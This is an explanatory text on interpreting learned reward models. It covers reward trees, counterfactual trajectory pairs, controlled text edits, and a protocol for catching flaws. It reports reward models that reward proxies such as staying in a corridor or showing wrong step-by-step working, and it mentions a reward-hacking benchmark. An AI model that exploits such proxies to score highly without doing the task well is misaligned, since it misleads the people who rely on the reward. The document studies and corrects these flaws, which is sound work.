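$$-\left(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{sight error} + 5 \times \text{roll} + 100 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{altitude} < 50]\right)$$

where the sight error is the angle between the jet's nose and the other jet. The tree had 17 leaves. One of its thresholds was an altitude of 50, exactly where the penalty begins, and the agent went below that altitude in only 8 of 500 flights. But the tree had not learned the ideal distance of 20, because its lowest threshold on distance was 43.3.

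No question in the tree separates a distance of 20 from one of 40, so changing the distance from 20 to 40 can't change the reward, whatever the values of the other 28 features. A heatmap couldn't establish this. A slice over distance and altitude might be a uniform colour below 43.3, but that could change with other reference values.

A tree also lets a reader trace a reward back to the data, which a heatmap doesn't show. The low reward in the leaf for altitudes below 50 came from 30 time steps in four flights. In 49 comparisons between a flight that entered this leaf and one that visited the neighbouring leaf, the evaluator always preferred the second flight. Another leaf, for states far from the other jet, got an undeserved reward because it contained only one step, which came from one of the best flights.

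Bewley and Lecue used the thresholds in a reward tree, trained on comparisons from 62 people, to diagnose a failure. A simulated car was supposed to drive to a goal but sometimes made no attempt to reach it. The tree correctly gave the highest reward near the goal, but it also penalised leaving a corridor between vertical positions −1.64 and 1.68. Inside that corridor, it rewarded some states in which the car faced away from the goal. The car had always started facing right, and most successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead, so the tree had learned to use staying in the corridor as a proxy for success.

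One drawback of trees here is that each question involves only one input, so a tree can only approximate a curved boundary with a staircase. Suppose a tree divides the vehicle's speed into bands of 10 m/s and uses the braking distance at the top of each band. It would penalise a vehicle doing 11 m/s on a dry road at any distance under 29 m, although that vehicle can stop in 9 m. A heatmap shows such a curve much better.

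The other drawback is that a tree describes only its own rewards. If the reward in use is a neural network, a tree trained on the same comparisons may have learned something different. The tree is still useful for choosing which slices to plot. If it splits on an input that the heatmap holds constant, the next heatmap should have that input on an axis.

### Counterfactual trajectories

Slices and trees both describe the reward of single steps, but people often want to know which behaviour a model encourages. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) compares two short courses of action that begin in the same state, and their average rewards.

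Suppose the invented vehicle approaches the obstacle at 20 m/s from 60 m away on a dry road, and its reward is recorded once a second. If it keeps its speed, it is at 60, 40 and 20 m, with rewards of 0.67, 0.67 and −4.33, which average −1.00. If it slows to 14 m/s after the first second, it is at 60, 40 and 26 m, with rewards of 0.67, 0.47 and 0.47, which average 0.53. Comparing the two runs shows that the reward favours slowing down early. To see this on a heatmap, the viewer would have to work out both paths and add up the rewards shown by the colours along each one.

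Both paths come from actions in the environment, so they contain no impossible states. However, comparing them gives little information about where the reward drops, and the paths usually differ in several ways. In an illustration from Wehner and colleagues, one car drives straight and gets +4, while another swerves towards the next lane and gets +2. The model might give less reward for swerving, for being near the other lane, or for both.

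Most pairs of paths would be uninformative, so the method searches for good ones. It scores each pair on six criteria:

- The two rewards differ a lot.
- The paths are otherwise similar.
- The pair covers a situation that earlier pairs did not.
- The paths start where the choice of action matters.
- An agent trained on this reward might plausibly take the alternative path.
- Both paths are short.

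One search algorithm explores possible actions with a version of Monte Carlo tree search. The other deviates from the original path for a few steps and then follows the trained policy. The first is more thorough but took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with about 5 seconds for the second.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. They trained the reward model by inverse reinforcement learning on 1,000 demonstrations. They then trained a second neural network on 800 pairs to stand in for human readers. Its inputs were 46 hand-designed features of each path, such as the average distance from an object, and its task was to predict the rewards of paths outside its training data.

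The network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the reward model's true output, so they accounted for no more than about 36% of the variation in reward. Pairs from the thorough search worked best, and randomly generated pairs worked much worse. Among the six criteria, a large difference in reward was the most strongly related to how much the network learned.

The explanations therefore contain information about the reward, but someone who has studied 800 of them could still be badly wrong about a new path. Part of the problem may be the reward model, which often gave different rewards to apparently similar situations. Wehner and colleagues also did not test any people, who could not learn from 800 examples and 46 features at once as a network can. They used only one reward function, in one environment.

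### Controlled edits for models that score text

Reward models for chatbots take a prompt and a response as input and return a score. Text has no obvious equivalent of speed or distance to plot on an axis. The closest thing to moving along an axis is to edit one property of a response, keep everything else the same, and score the new version.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) automates this. A language model, the explainer, is given two responses to the same prompt and told which one scored higher. It suggests specific behaviours that might account for the difference, such as "uses bullet points". Another language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes if the reward rises after the addition and falls after the removal. *RewardExplainer* also trains the explainer on these results, so that it learns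 to suggest behaviours that pass.

The test used 300 new pairs of responses for each of three reward models. The table shows how often a suggestion passed in both directions. The ranges cover three language models used as the explainer, and the second column gives results for an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes.

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o without training | RewardExplainer |
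|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21% | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 23% | 35% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 43–45% |

Even the best explainer failed more than half the time. In a separate test, its suggestions were enough to predict which response had scored higher 82% to 92% of the time. So an explanation can fit the original preference and still fail when someone changes the text. Atrey and colleagues found the same weakness in explanations of saliency maps.

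RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. It gave 4.8 to a step-by-step solution ending in v = 24, and 2.4 to a response that stated only v = 4. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first response lowered its score by 3.6. The model evidently rewards the appearance of working through a problem, even when the working is wrong.

He and colleagues used such findings to build training data that discourage superficial preferences. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7% on a benchmark of reward hacking, where a response earns a high score without being good. An equal amount of ordinary training data raised accuracy to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the explanations.

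#### The difficulty of changing only one thing

A text edit nearly always changes more than intended. In one example, an editor asked to add a reference to the source of the information changed "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems." The reward rose by 1.2, but the new answer is also longer and more polite, and it corrects the singular to a plural. Any of these changes could have contributed to the increase.

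He and colleagues reduce the problem by identifying the exact words that express the behaviour and asking the editor to stay close to them. Two language models rated the edits from 1 to 10 for minimal change. The average was between 9.2 and 9.6, compared with 8.0 to 9.4 for edits without this guidance. The gain was largest for removals. But one of the two models had also made the edits, and a high rating doesn't rule out a small side effect that the reward model is sensitive to.

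Comparing two edited texts is safer than comparing an edited text with an original, because any traces the editor leaves in everything it writes will largely cancel out. One can have an editor remove the property from a response, have the same editor put it back, and compare the two versions. He et al. mention an earlier method of this kind, called double-rewrite correction.

The effect of an edit also depends on the rest of the response. Adding a description of a MacBook's physical structure raised the reward by 5.7 when the answer claimed that the MacBook had four legs, but removing a similar description from a good answer lowered it by only 0.7. One way to test for such interactions is to write four versions of a response, with and without each of two properties, such as bullet points and a direct opening answer. If bullet points raise the reward from 1.0 to 1.8 without the direct answer,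 but from 2.0 to 2.1 with it, the properties interact. The four rewards form a two-by-two heatmap, though filling each cell requires writing a new text rather than just changing a number.

### A combined protocol

For a reward model with measurable inputs, one can combine these methods as follows:

1. Draw slices at several reference values and plot the training states over them. If the maps are too noisy to read, simplify the reward with potential shaping first.
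2. Turn each impression into a claim with an intervention and a predicted number. Include at least one change that should move the shape and one that should not.
3. Train a reward tree on the same feedback. Draw new slices for any input that it splits on and the first maps held constant.
4. Start pairs of trajectories on either side of each important edge and check that the model prefers the behaviour it should.
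5. Train a policy on the reward and plot its rollouts over the maps. Note where it leaves the training data, and compare its behaviour with the claims from step 2.
6. Collect feedback on the states where a claim failed or the policy did something unexpected. Then retrain the reward model and repeat the checks.

The first four steps come before the policy because they usually take less work and make the viewer commit to predictions that the rollouts can prove wrong. For a text model, controlled edits replace the slices, and the rollouts are the responses of a language model trained on the reward.

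Bewley and Lecue describe a case in which the last two steps were essential. One person gave feedback on a simulated spacecraft that had to land gently. Bewley and Lecue plotted the learned reward as coloured rectangles over height and vertical speed. The reward was high near the ground at any speed, and rollouts on the same plot showed the craft descending fast and crashing. In a new run, they spread the same number of comparisons over a longer part of the agent's training, so that the person could react to such descents. The new reward penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the craft slowed down as it approached the ground.
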